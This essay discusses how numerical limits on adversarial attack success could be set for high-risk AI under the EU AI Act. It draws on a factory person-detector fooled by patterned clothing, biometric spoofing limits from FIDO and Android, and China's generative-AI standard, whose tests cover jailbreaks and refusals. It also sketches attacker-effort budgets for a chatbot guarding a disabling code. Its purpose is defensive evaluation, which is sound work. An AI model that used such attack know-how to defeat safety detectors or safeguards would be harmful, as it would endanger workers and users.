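Bisconti and Galisai give the example of software that helps doctors decide which patients to treat first. A clinical profile would use the tests from the horizontal standard and add a minimum sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy people that the software classifies correctly. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits. For the factory, a horizontal standard could define how to compute, print and film an attack pattern. A machinery profile could then set the size of the pattern, the postures to test and the highest acceptable rate of missed people.

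Even a sector may be too broad for one number. Tamponi and colleagues compare two systems that use the same type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested one, for kidney cancer, with six kinds of adversarial attack. They tested the other, for tuberculosis, by training it on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and trying it on American ones. A limit on attack success for all medical imaging would not address the differences between hospitals that mattered for the tuberculosis system. A profile should therefore cover a specific use, such as cameras that stop a machine when a person approaches.

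To keep such profiles current, Tamponi and colleagues propose a shared repository of good practice. The European standards organisations would maintain it, and providers could suggest new methods and report their experience between official updates. This would help with the technical question, because a provider could see which attacks others had used and with what results. It would help less with the value question. If ten manufacturers had each chosen a limit of 15%, a provider could see that the limit was common but not whether anyone had a good reason for it.

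A sector committee has the same authority as a horizontal one, and manufacturers are likely to be influential there too. Responsibility is also divided, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that sector and digital authorities may each assume the other is checking. A machinery inspector could treat the patterned shirt as a cybersecurity matter, while an AI authority could treat it as an ordinary case of a worker defeating a safeguard.

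### Lawmakers and the Commission

Elected lawmakers have the strongest claim to answer the value question because they debate in public, voters can remove them, and courts can review what they adopt. But they have the least technical knowledge, and changing any figure they wrote into the AI Act would take another amendment.

They could avoid much of this difficulty by setting the limit in terms of harm. For instance, a law might require that an AI safety component expose workers to no more risk than the conventional device it replaces. Engineers would then have to work out the attack success rate for each type of machine.

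The Commission has several ways to get a number without new legislation. It can ask the standards bodies for one, as it did in general terms in 2023. Nolte and colleagues note that it must also issue guidelines on applying Article 15 and encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. They suggest the guidelines explain how to choose a metric when a provider uses accuracy to measure robustness.

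The Commission can also adopt "common specifications" itself as a back-up when standards are not ready. According to Kilian and colleagues, one of the conditions is that the standards bodies have failed to deliver by the deadline. CEN and CENELEC's missed deadlines appear to satisfy this condition. Kilian and colleagues add that the Commission can't use this power if it expects a harmonised standard before it could finish adopting the specifications. The case for stepping in is stronger for robustness, which has no public draft yet, than for risk management or cybersecurity.

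This power may soon change. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed new rules on standard-setting in October 2026. The rules would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests, clarify the use of common specifications, and allow wider use, under defined conditions, of technical specifications from outside the official standards bodies. That could bring in good work faster, but a number set by a private organisation would raise the same questions of legitimacy as one set by a committee.

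### Assessors, customers and insurers

An independent assessor sees many systems and learns what comparable products achieve. According to the white paper by Schweighofer and colleagues, TÜV Austria's catalogue requires an assessment of possible attacks, which generally means defining a meaningful measure of how large an alteration is. It also requires an assessment of possible defences and a test with state-of-the-art attacks that suit the model and its use. If the developer has added a defence, the assessment must show how much robustness that defence adds. The white paper gives no pass mark for any of these requirements.

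The Weizenbaum Institute's paper calls for independent audits of high-risk systems. An audit can show whether a provider measured honestly and followed its own risk analysis, but it doesn't entitle the assessor to decide how much risk workers should bear. Without a published limit, an assessor who refuses a certificate at 8% is making that decision in private, and the provider may go to a more lenient assessor. Assessors also sell their services, and Doms, one of the three authors who want compulsory statistical tests, works for one of them, TÜV Austria. That is a reason to want someone other than an assessor to set the limit, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

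The customer knows the factory, including how often the machine jams and how many people work nearby. It can write any limit into the purchase contract, and the provider can negotiate or decline the order. The contract can be stricter than the law but can't waive workers' legal protections. Customers' requirements also influence companies outside the AI Act's standards. Kilian and colleagues found that some of these companies plan to follow the standards anyway because their customers may have to comply with the high-risk rules.

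A customer has mixed interests, since accidents and needless stops both cost money. The people most at risk are not parties to the contract, so a customer should consult them or their safety representatives before agreeing to a limit. A worker who puts on the patterned shirt has arguably accepted some risk, but can't accept it for a colleague who leans into the machine at the wrong moment.

An insurer can refuse cover or charge more for a detector that is easy to fool. It knows what accidents cost, and the DGUV surveys show that an accident insurer may also know a lot about how workers defeat safeguards. But without past claims involving patterned clothing, it has no data to calculate a limit on the attack success rate from. It would also tend to base its limit on the claims it has to pay, which may not reflect the full harm of an injury.

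### Fixed numbers in horizontal standards

The main argument for leaving the number open is that it depends on context. This rules out a single success rate for all AI systems, but some parts of a threshold depend much less on how the system is used. A horizontal standard could require every high-risk system to undergo at least one adaptive attack and to meet its limit at 95% confidence, leaving only the perturbation budget and the success rate to a sector profile. Bisconti and Galisai make a more limited suggestion, that standards could require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics and have laboratories report how much the results vary between runs.

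Another argument is that any number soon becomes obsolete. According to The Brussels Times, European standards take six years on average to develop, and the Commission wants to cut that to four. Tamponi and colleagues point out that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. A standard that named today's strongest clothing pattern might therefore be testing against a weak one by the time it was published.

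This objection is stronger against fixed attacks than against fixed limits, because a more effective pattern doesn't make injuries any more acceptable. A committee could fix the highest acceptable rate of missed people and refer to a list of attacks that experts update regularly. Kilian and colleagues favour standards of this general kind, which set the outcome and let developers choose how to achieve it, but say the committees would need more technical experts to write them. Compliance would be less predictable for providers, since a detector that passed in March could fail in September because someone had published a better attack. Each assessment could use a dated edition of the list, with checks after release to cover newer attacks.

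Critics can also object that developers will train for any test they know. Nessler and colleagues make this point about fixed test sets. Once certification depends on one, nobody can rule out that information about it reaches the training process. They propose drawing fresh samples, and the threshold can still be public. For the factory detector, an assessor could compute new patterns against the finished model and show them to the developer only after the test. Leaving the threshold open also allows gaming, because the provider can then choose a favorable metric or a weak attack.

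A limit that is too lenient is a more serious danger. Providers might stop improving once they reached it, and the presumption of conformity would protect them. A committee with little evidence of how attack success translates into injuries does better to set no number than to give a guess legal force. For now, this is a good reason for horizontal committees to leave the success rate open, but a weaker one for a sector committee that deals with a single use and has accident data.

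When nobody knows a suitable threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release with safeguards and close monitoring. The manufacturer could first install the detector on machines behind a conventional fence, then on unfenced machines that run slowly. Because the detector's own log contains no entry for a person it missed, the manufacturer would have to compare it with the independent monitor's log.

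### Where to look for a binding number

Before setting its own threshold, a provider should look for an existing one, starting with the sources that have the most legal force. It should check that any threshold it finds covers deliberate attacks and the same use as its own system. For example, a limit on random hardware failures does not cover attacks that use a patterned shirt to fool the system.

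1. Legislation on the product and on AI, including any common specifications from the Commission. For the factory arm, this means the Machinery Regulation as well as the AI Act. An amending regulation changed both in July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains, so older summaries may be out of date.

2. Harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, beginning with those for the specific type of machine. The first one cited for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), was the quality management standard, an unlikely place to find a limit on missed people.

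3. Other published standards for the same use, including those from outside the EU. A provider who chooses a more lenient limit than theirs should be able to explain why.

4. Purchase contracts, insurance conditions and the rules of any certification scheme the provider has joined. These can be stricter than the law, so the provider should check them even if it has already found a number.

If none of these supplies a suitable number, the provider has to set its own, after consulting customers and the people who will work near the arm.

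## Where numerical limits on attacks already exist

The general AI standards leave the limit to developers, but the FIDO Alliance and Google have both set maximum success rates for attacks on biometric systems, which recognise people by their face, fingerprint, iris or voice. An attacker can try to fool one of these systems with a presentation attack, such as holding a photograph of a phone's owner up to the camera or pressing a gelatin copy of their fingerprint onto the sensor. As with the patterned shirt in the factory, the attacker puts a physical object in front of a sensor to make a model give the wrong output.

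### The FIDO Alliance's limits

The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that promotes logging in without passwords. It certifies biometric components, such as the fingerprint readers in phones, and software for remote identity checks, which compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), version 4.1, contains the limits for both. Its *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists this version as the active one for identity checks.

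FIDO limits the impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is the share of attacks in which the system accepts the fake. An attack may take several tries and ends when the system accepts or rejects the person.

| Certification | Limit for each type of attack | Limit for all attacks together |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric component, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% (22 of 150) | None |
| Biometric component, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% (10 of 150) | None |
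| Face identity check, both levels | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

For the test, an accredited laboratory recruits 15 people and chooses 14 types of fake, six simple and eight harder. It makes one fake of each type for every person, 210 in all, and uses each one ten times. That gives 150 attacks per type and 2,100 in total.

Identity checks need both limits. A system that accepted 10 of 150 attacks of each type would meet every per-type limit, but its overall rate would be 6.7%. With only the overall limit, a system could accept 84 of 150 attacks with one kind of mask and still pass, as long as it rejected everything else.

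Even these limits are unclear at the boundary. One clause requires an overall rate below 4%, which allows up to 83 accepted attacks, while a note allows exactly 4%, or 84.

Some of FIDO's other rules make the result harder to manipulate. The laboratory has to check that its fakes work, for example by trying them on another system that has no spoof detection, so a product gets no credit for rejecting a badly made mask. The vendor chooses the system's sensitivity but can't change it during the test. At that setting, the system may reject the rightful user no more than 5% or 7% of the time, depending on the certification level, so it can't pass by rejecting everybody. A test of the factory detector needs a similar limit on unnecessary stops, because a detector that always stops the arm would never miss a person in a patterned shirt.

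The laboratory must also give the vendor its recipes and materials "well in advance of testing", so the vendor can tune the product to those particular fakes. Nessler and colleagues' objection to fixed test sets applies here too. FIDO requires the laboratory to tailor four of the eight harder types to the product's technology, which makes the test more demanding, but the vendor receives those recipes as well.

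The number of attack types can also overstate how varied the attacks are, because FIDO counts each make and model of printer as a separate type. Several of the six simple attacks could therefore be the same photograph printed on different printers. FIDO's secretariat is supposed to keep the selections roughly equivalent between laboratories, which limits how many similar attacks a lenient laboratory could choose.

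### How FIDO's limits have changed

A body can publish a numerical limit and correct it later, as FIDO has done. Its January 2018 draft required a rate below 20% for five of six simple attack types and three of four harder ones, with a ceiling of 50% for every type. FIDO published version 1.0 in 2019 and changed the limit to 7% in August 2020. In September 2021, it added a lower certification level with a limit of 15%. It also increased the number of harder attack types from six to eight and reduced the number of test subjects from 25 to 15. In 2023, it added deepfake videos to the attacks.

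FIDO was able to keep its 7% limit after deepfakes appeared because the limit is separate from its list of attacks. This is some evidence against the objection that any fixed number soon becomes obsolete.

FIDO doesn't derive its 7% limit from an estimate of fraud or other harm. It says vendors are likely to aim for a much lower rate, because results vary between tests and they don't want to fail by chance. The FIDO Alliance's published certificate for an identity check from the company Aware is consistent with this. It gives a rate of 1.05%, equivalent to 22 accepted attacks out of 2,100, when the limit would have allowed about four times as many. One certificate is little evidence about the products that failed or never applied, but a buyer can compare the published rates and ask for a lower one than FIDO requires.

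### Android's classes

Google sets limits for Android phones. Biometric tests traditionally measured how often a system accepted the wrong person or rejected the right one. The Android Developers Blog (2018) explained that these metrics describe accuracy on random inputs and show little about how well a system resists an active attacker. Google therefore added a spoof acceptance rate for copies, such as photographs and voice recordings, and an imposter acceptance rate for people who mimic the user.

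Google now sorts biometrics into three classes. The strongest, Class 3, may accept up to 7% of spoofs, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*. According to Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*, the limits for the other two in July 2024 were as follows:

| Spoof acceptance rate | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All attack types together | 7–20% | 20–30% |
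| Simple attacks | At most 20% | At most 30% |
| Harder attacks | At most 30% | At most 40% |
| Any single attack type | At most 40% | At most 40% |

Google compensates for the higher rates by restricting what the weaker classes can do. Apps can't use a Class 1 biometric to confirm a user's identity. The phone requires its main unlocking method, such as a PIN, after 24 hours, or sooner if it has been idle for four hours or three attempts have failed. When Google first separated strong from weak biometrics in 2018, with a threshold of 7%, it also barred weak ones from authorising payments, according to Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication*.

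A machinery standard could also set different limits for different uses. A detector that is fooled fairly often by patterned clothing might be acceptable beside a slow-moving robot arm, while one used with a full-speed arm would have to meet a stricter limit. Manufacturers could then sell weaker detectors for the uses they suit, and would have less reason to press for one lenient limit for everyone.

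Google's specifications allow the strongest class to accept up to 7% of spoofs. Critics argued that the limit should be closer to 1%, Biometric Update reported. Google's choice is open to question, but critics could dispute it because the figure was public.

### ISO/IEC 30107-3 and the NIST guidelines

FIDO takes its metric from ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard that sets requirements for how a laboratory plans, carries out and reports tests of presentation attack detection. A supplier's statement that a laboratory tested a product "to ISO/IEC 30107-3" therefore doesn't show that the product resisted the attacks.

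The standard also leaves much of the test design to others. The Biometrics Security iTC, a group of specialists in evaluating biometric products, told NIST in 2023 that the 2017 edition mainly defined metrics and gave little information about how to perform the tests. ISO had withdrawn that edition in January 2023, and FIDO now refers to its replacement. FIDO still had to add the list of attacks, the number of people and attempts, and the limits. FIDO's limits of 4%, 7% and 15% all use the same metric, so the ISO standard doesn't tie that metric to a single pass mark.

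A related standard for mobile devices, ISO/IEC 30107-4, now includes FIDO's test design. Its final draft has a chapter for the FIDO profile and a mandatory annex on FIDO's evaluation requirements. This arrangement is close to the sector profiles that Bisconti and Galisai want for AI. A provider who needs the limits should still take them from FIDO's current edition, because FIDO can revise them without waiting for ISO.

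NIST's guidelines are a weaker example. Biometric logins fall under SP 800-63B, whose fourth edition is *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues. The 15% figure in the public debate comes from a draft of a different volume, SP 800-63A, which covers the initial check of a person's identity. That draft required an attack acceptance rate below this figure for remote checks. FaceTec, which sells face verification, objected that the limit was too lax and that the draft didn't require compliance with a test standard such as ISO/IEC 30107-3.

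A draft for identity checks doesn't set a limit for logins, so it would be wrong to cite SP 800-63B for the 15% figure. FaceTec has a commercial interest in strict limits that its competitors might fail. Its second objection is still sound, because a vendor could meet a limit stated only as a percentage by testing with weak fakes.

### China's standard for generative AI services

China's GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), seems to be a broader example. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, mainly those that could influence public opinion. It supports the procedures for registering such services, but CSET, a research centre that published an English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter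 measures are.

Under clause 5.2, at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and incitement to subvert state power. An appendix of reference methods explains how to test this and adds limits on refusals.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
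| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The two limits on refusals work well together, since a model can't pass by refusing everything or by answering everything. The 90% limit covers all risks combined, so a model can still pass if it fails every question on one of the more serious risks. The bank needs only 50 questions on each of these, and if it has exactly 50 on one of them and 2,000 in total, failing all 50 lowers the score by just 2.5 percentage points. FIDO avoids this weakness by setting a limit for each type of attack.

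The questions are meant to provoke unsafe answers, but they don't have to be adversarial. No one has to disguise a question, adapt it to the model or keep rewording it until the model answers unsafely. A provider could include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, but could also pass without them.

A separate clause of GB/T 45654-2025 requires providers to monitor inputs for adversarial attacks. Assessors check this by reviewing the monitoring procedures, detection methods and logs, but the standard sets no maximum attack success rate. Its 90% pass rate applies to ordinary safety tests, so it isn't a precedent for robust accuracy. It does show that a standard can set a pass rate for such tests across a wide range of AI services.

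### What made a fixed number possible

Biometric systems have a narrow task and an obvious way to fail. A phone either unlocks for a fake finger or stays locked, and a laboratory can record the result automatically. It's much harder to judge whether a paragraph of generated text contains one of 31 risks. The factory detector is more like the phone, because the arm either stops for the person in the patterned shirt or keeps moving.

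FIDO also has a catalogue of attacks, graded by the time, skill, equipment and personal data they require. Level A covers attacks that a layperson can prepare within a day, such as displaying a photo from social media. Level B allows up to a week and some proficiency, enough for a paper mask or a video of the person. Level C includes silicone masks and other expert work. The limits apply only to Levels A and B, so 7% is a limit on fairly easy attacks. Without the catalogue, FIDO would have to set one limit for everything from a printed photo to a custom-made mask, and vendors could reasonably complain that it was meaningless for photos or impossible to meet for masks.

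To make results comparable, FIDO accredits the testing laboratories and checks that the fakes they use are roughly equivalent. Android phones also need independent testing of their spoof acceptance rate, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*. Neither arrangement removes every conflict of interest, since FIDO's vendors pay the laboratories that test them.

Both organisations can also withhold something that manufacturers want. FIDO's secretariat can reject a laboratory's report, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Biometric Component Certification Process and Requirements*. FIDO also certifies authenticators, the devices or software that prove a user's identity. Authenticators that use biometrics must include a certified biometric component from level 3 upwards, but this is optional at the two lowest levels. Phone makers must meet Google's requirements to take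 part in the Android ecosystem.

FIDO's authority comes from the market rather than voters. The editors of its requirements include people from Amazon and iProov, a company that sells face verification, so the doubts about industry influence on European committees also apply here. Those doubts matter less when the worst outcome is a lost certificate than when meeting a numerical limit creates a legal presumption of conformity.

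A fixed limit was probably easier to agree on because biometric systems have other defences. FIDO requires face identity checks to stop after five transactions. If each attack has a 7% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30%.

That is already a high chance for someone trying to open a bank account in another person's name. With 50 attempts it would be about 97%. Nobody limits how often a worker can walk up to the arm, and the worker can lose a hand if an attack succeeds. The factory therefore shouldn't adopt FIDO's 7%, though it could reuse much of the test design.

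If 15 people each wore 14 patterns and approached the machine ten times in each pattern, a factory version of the test would take 2,100 walks, or 70 hours at two minutes per walk. A manufacturer could manage that for a product it sells in quantity. The machinery sector would still need an agreed catalogue of patterns, laboratories able to reproduce them, and someone with the power to reject a detector that fails.

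### What the limits leave out

The largest gap in FIDO's limits is that they don't cover injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false image or video directly into the software. Version 4.1 requires vendors of face identity checks to document their protection against these attacks, but the laboratory checks only the documents. Injection attacks could succeed 100% of the time without affecting the result of the presentation attack test.

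Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories considers injection attacks the industry's main fear in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*. They take more effort to set up, but attackers can repeat them on a large scale. The article also says that FIDO has added injection requirements to its component certification. Ingenium tests biometric products, so it benefits from demand for new tests, but others are working on the problem too. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the laboratory iBeta already tests products against a European specification, and that ISO and IEC plan to publish their own standard in 2027.

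Specialists disagree about how well existing tests cover presentation attacks. Allgrove calls detection systems for them "fairly mature". Schuckers, who helped write FIDO's requirements and has for years run public competitions in detecting fakes, concludes in *Challenges in Biometrics* (2026) that presentation attack detection is "still not a solved problem". These views are easier to reconcile than they sound, because a certificate may be good evidence that a system resists cheap, familiar fakes but poor evidence that it resists new ones.

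FIDO also deliberately leaves some attacks out of its laboratory tests, including the expert attacks in Level C, identical twins, and fingerprint moulds made with the owner's help. These exclusions are defensible for a phone, since a thief can rarely count on the owner's cooperation. But in the factory, the people who know the machine best may be the ones trying to get past its detector, so a catalogue limited to attacks by outsiders could miss the most likely attackers.

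FIDO's examples of attacks on face recognition are photographs, videos, deepfakes and masks. They don't include computed patterns, such as the printed eyeglass frames that Vassilev and colleagues describe. A laboratory might include such frames among the four attack types it tailors to the product, but it doesn't have to. A certified system could therefore reject nearly every paper mask and still be easy to fool with an adversarial example.

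The tests also measure only impersonation. FIDO's definition of a presentation attack includes attempts to avoid being recognised, but the accept rate counts only fakes the system accepts as the real user. FIDO has no limit for attacks like the patterned shirt, which the worker wears to avoid being detected at all.

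## Specifying the attack the system must withstand

Unlike FIDO, the provider of the factory detector has no catalogue of attacks to test against, so it must write its own description of the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise developers to justify any limit they place on the attacker. They also say that an attack outside the stated limits doesn't refute a developer's claim of robustness. A narrow description therefore protects the provider and leaves the customer with more of the risk.

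### The 8/255 budget

Under the 8/255 budget, the attacker may change each pixel's red, green and blue values separately, by up to 8 steps. A pixel with values 120, 64 and 200 can become anything from 112, 56 and 192 to 128, 72 and 208. This is an ℓ∞ (L-infinity) budget, which limits only the largest change to any single value.

The usual test images for this budget come from the CIFAR-10 collection and are only 32 by 32 pixels. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the attacker can set most of them to any of 17 values. That allows up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of each image, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

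Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier research, which had chosen them so that any change within the budget should leave the correct label the same. A picture of a horse, for example, should still show a horse. Testers need this property because they mark the model's answers against the original labels. But they can't use it to judge risk, because it doesn't show how often attackers make changes of this size, why they would stop at 8 steps instead of 12, or how much harm they do when they succeed.

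An attack can change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small study in which people classified altered images that had fooled their best model. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, so people would score about 90% on this test. A buyer who demanded 95% robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore require a model to match some labels that people reject.

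### What models achieve at 8/255

The model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained is first on the RobustBench leaderboard, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It dates from 2024 and was still in first place in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Its attack success rate is

1 − 73.71/93.68 ≈ 21%.

A model on the same leaderboard trained without any defence has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A well-known defence from 2018 reaches 44.04% robust accuracy. Defences have improved a lot since then, but Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that larger models and more data will be enough. They estimate that matching human robustness this way would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips, even with unlimited training images.

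The score also depends on the task. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size but 100 classes instead of 10, and the best robust accuracy at the same budget is 42.66%, according to RobustBench. That corresponds to an attack success rate of 43%.

The record on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack used to measure it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust model, a modified version of the one by Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the standard sequence of four attacks that RobustBench runs on every model. A stronger attack reduced the score to 73.10%, which puts the model second on the leaderboard.

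These scores can help a provider recognise an impossible demand. For example, no model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard would meet a limit of 5% successful attacks at 8/255. The scores are much less useful for the factory, where the model has a different task and the attacker uses a different method.

### The objection that real attackers have more freedom

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice. They didn't find a convincing one. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, roughly as follows:

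| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past copyright detection |
| Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past guards and a face recognition camera |
| Anything with the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
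| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

Viewers of the boxing match know the video has been altered and don't mind, just as colleagues in the factory who also want the machine to keep running may not mind a strange shirt.

Gilmer and colleagues also point out that attackers often have easier options. Computing stickers that make a vision system misread a stop sign takes skill, but anyone can knock the sign over, and that works in any light. In the factory, a worker could put tape over the camera or hold up a sheet of cardboard. The provider should deal with these simpler attacks first, because a detector that resists computed patterns is of little use if tape defeats it.

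Robustness within a pixel budget may not carry over to other attacks either. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for recognising handwritten digits, designed to withstand changes of up to 30% of the brightness range. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassification, after a median of six attempts per digit and with no knowledge of the model.

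Carlini and colleagues accept that pixel budgets are "highly limited" and don't match real threats very well, but defend them as precise enough for researchers to compare results. They also argue that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Croce and colleagues similarly call robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient.

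That argument works best when the realistic attacker can do everything the pixel attacker can. The worker in the patterned shirt can't, because they control their clothes but not the pixels of the floor behind them. A detector could therefore fail at 8/255 and still resist every printable shirt. A pixel test may give the factory a cheap early warning, but the provider shouldn't accept or reject the detector based on it.

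Gilmer and colleagues also object that defences often cause more ordinary errors. An attacker can exploit these by trying unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Bunzel has since found that, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, defended models are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than undefended models of the same or a similar design. The most robust model in the comparison gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended model of any design.

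In the same paper, Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the others about how to weigh these errors. An attacker can find some errors easily and repeat them at will, which makes them worse than their share of a test set would indicate. Goodfellow thinks developers should weigh accuracy with and without an attacker according to the conditions in which they expect to use the model. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

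The same calculation is worth doing for the factory. Suppose a defence reduces misses of people wearing the pattern from 60% to 10%, but increases misses of people in ordinary clothing from 2% to 4%. If p is the share of approaches in which someone wears the pattern, the defence reduces the total number of misses only if

50p > 2(1 − p), or p > 3.8%.

With 50 patterned approaches among 10,000 a year, p is 0.5%. The defence would prevent 25 misses a year and cause 199 new ones.

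This treats all misses as equally dangerous, which they probably aren't. An ordinary miss may last for a single frame, while an effective pattern can hide its wearer for the whole approach. Still, a provider that specifies a stronger attack without checking ordinary misses could make the machine more dangerous for people who aren't wearing one.

### A printed pattern as the budget

A pixel budget, which limits how much each pixel may change, can't describe the patterned shirt. Suppose the camera produces a 1,920 × 1,080 image that covers a width of 8 metres at a distance of 4 metres. A pattern 40 cm wide and 50 cm high, facing the camera at that distance, takes up 96 × 120 pixels, or about 0.6% of the image. The print may turn dark blue into white there, changing some pixel values by more than 200 out of 255. A budget of 8/255 would therefore exclude the shirt, while a budget of 255/255 would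 include it but also let the attacker replace the whole image with a picture of an empty floor.

The provider should instead set limits on the physical object and the conditions in which the attacker uses it. The values below are examples, and a real provider would take its own from the machine's risk assessment and a factory visit.

| Part of the specification | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 60 × 60 cm on the front and on the back | The largest print that fits on a work coat |
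| Position | Chest, back, shoulders and headwear | Ceiling cameras see people from above |
| Distance from the camera | 2 to 8 m | The range in which the detector has to slow or stop the arm |
| Posture | Standing, walking, crouching and bending over the machine | What workers do when they clear a jam |
| Lighting | 150 to 1,000 lux, including light from one side | The darkest and brightest conditions in which the arm runs |
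| Production | Any colours from a commercial fabric printer | What a worker can order online |
| Knowledge | A copy of the detector, including its defences | One expert can design a pattern for many wearers |

Patch size needs the most careful justification. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one defence helped against a patch but made no significant difference when the patch's sides were 1.5 times as long. On a person filling a box 1.8 m high and 0.6 m wide, those patches would be about 38 cm and 57 cm square. A provider that set a limit of 40 cm would need to explain why nobody in the factory could wear a larger patch.

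The factory's rules could provide that explanation. If everyone near the arm has to wear a plain vest and supervisors enforce this, a large pattern is much less likely. But the detector's safety then depends on the rule, so the provider has to state it in the instructions for use. Supervisors may also be absent on a night shift, when a worker is alone with a jammed machine.

The pattern's position is easy to get wrong because research photographs usually show it on the chest of someone facing the camera. The ceiling camera captures mostly the head and shoulders of a standing worker and the back of one bending over.

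The pattern shrinks in the image as the wearer moves away. At 8 metres, the 40 × 50 cm print covers 48 × 60 pixels, and its fine details may blur. But the person also appears smaller, and so is harder to detect. The provider can't tell in advance which distance is worst, so it should specify the whole range. The same applies to lighting, since dim light dulls the printed colours but also makes the person harder to see.

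The table assumes that the attacker has a copy of the detector. This is reasonable even when the wearer is a machine operator, because the operator doesn't have to design the pattern. Somebody with the right skills could design it once and put the file online, and any worker could then have it printed. The specification should therefore describe the designer's knowledge as well as the wearer's resources.

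Following a long-standing principle in security, Carlini and colleagues say developers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A developer may keep a small piece of information secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. A neural network installed in hundreds of cameras is a poor choice for this secret, because replacing it means updating and retesting every camera.

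The provider should also list the attacks that the specification leaves out, such as putting tape over the lens, pointing bright lamps at the camera and tampering with its software. Each of these needs its own safeguard. For example, a camera can often detect that its lens is covered, and the arm can then stop.

### Attacker effort as the budget

For some systems, it makes no sense to measure the size of an attack in pixels or centimetres. Suppose the factory also has a chatbot that answers maintenance questions and must not reveal the code that disables the arm's speed limit. A limit on the number of altered words would allow an attacker to add "not", which can reverse a prompt's meaning, but would rule out rewriting every sentence, which may leave the meaning unchanged. There may also be no original prompt to compare with, because the attacker can write one from scratch.

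The provider can instead specify the attack by limiting the attacker's effort. It might require the chatbot to withstand someone with an ordinary user account, access to published attack methods and no inside knowledge, who spends up to eight hours and sends up to 500 prompts.

Some of these limits are more realistic than others. A limit on prompts is reasonable if the chatbot blocks an account that exceeds it. Such a limit can matter because, as Carlini and colleagues note, attackers without a copy of an image classifier can need more than 100,000 queries. But the provider can't limit what attackers compute on their own computers, and Carlini and colleagues see few realistic cases in which an attacker with a copy of the model could compute 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000.

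Security engineers already grade attackers by effort. Common Criteria (2022), the evaluation method for an international scheme that certifies IT products, has four grades of "attack potential": Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High. The evaluator tries to break into the product as an attacker of the chosen grade would. At the lowest levels of analysis, the evaluator searches public information for known weaknesses. At higher levels, they also study the product's design documents in a structured way.

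IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, is more relevant to the factory and defines four security levels. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, and level 2 covers deliberate ones by people with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 adds sophisticated means and specialist knowledge of control systems, and level 4 adds extensive resources and high motivation. A worker who orders a patterned shirt online would fit level 2, but the person who designed it might fit level 3. A provider aiming for level 2 would have to decide whether ready-made patterns count as simple means, and they should, because they are easy to copy.

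Car manufacturers rate the attack more than the attacker. Under the automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, engineers can assess risk by combining an attack's feasibility with its impact. No Magic's software for such analyses has users rate five factors: elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the item or component, window of opportunity and equipment. These factors would also make a good checklist for the chatbot. Window of opportunity is easy to overlook, but an attacker who can use the chatbot only during a supervised shift is in a weaker position than one who can use it from home.

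A grade alone doesn't show how often attacks succeed. A Common Criteria evaluator gives a yes-or-no answer on whether an attacker of the chosen grade could exploit a weakness. That suits a password check, which should never accept a wrong password, but it suits a neural network less well, because the same attack may work on one input in three or one in 3,000. Without a rate, the provider can't estimate how many attacks will succeed in a year, so it can't use the harm they would do to set a tolerable limit.

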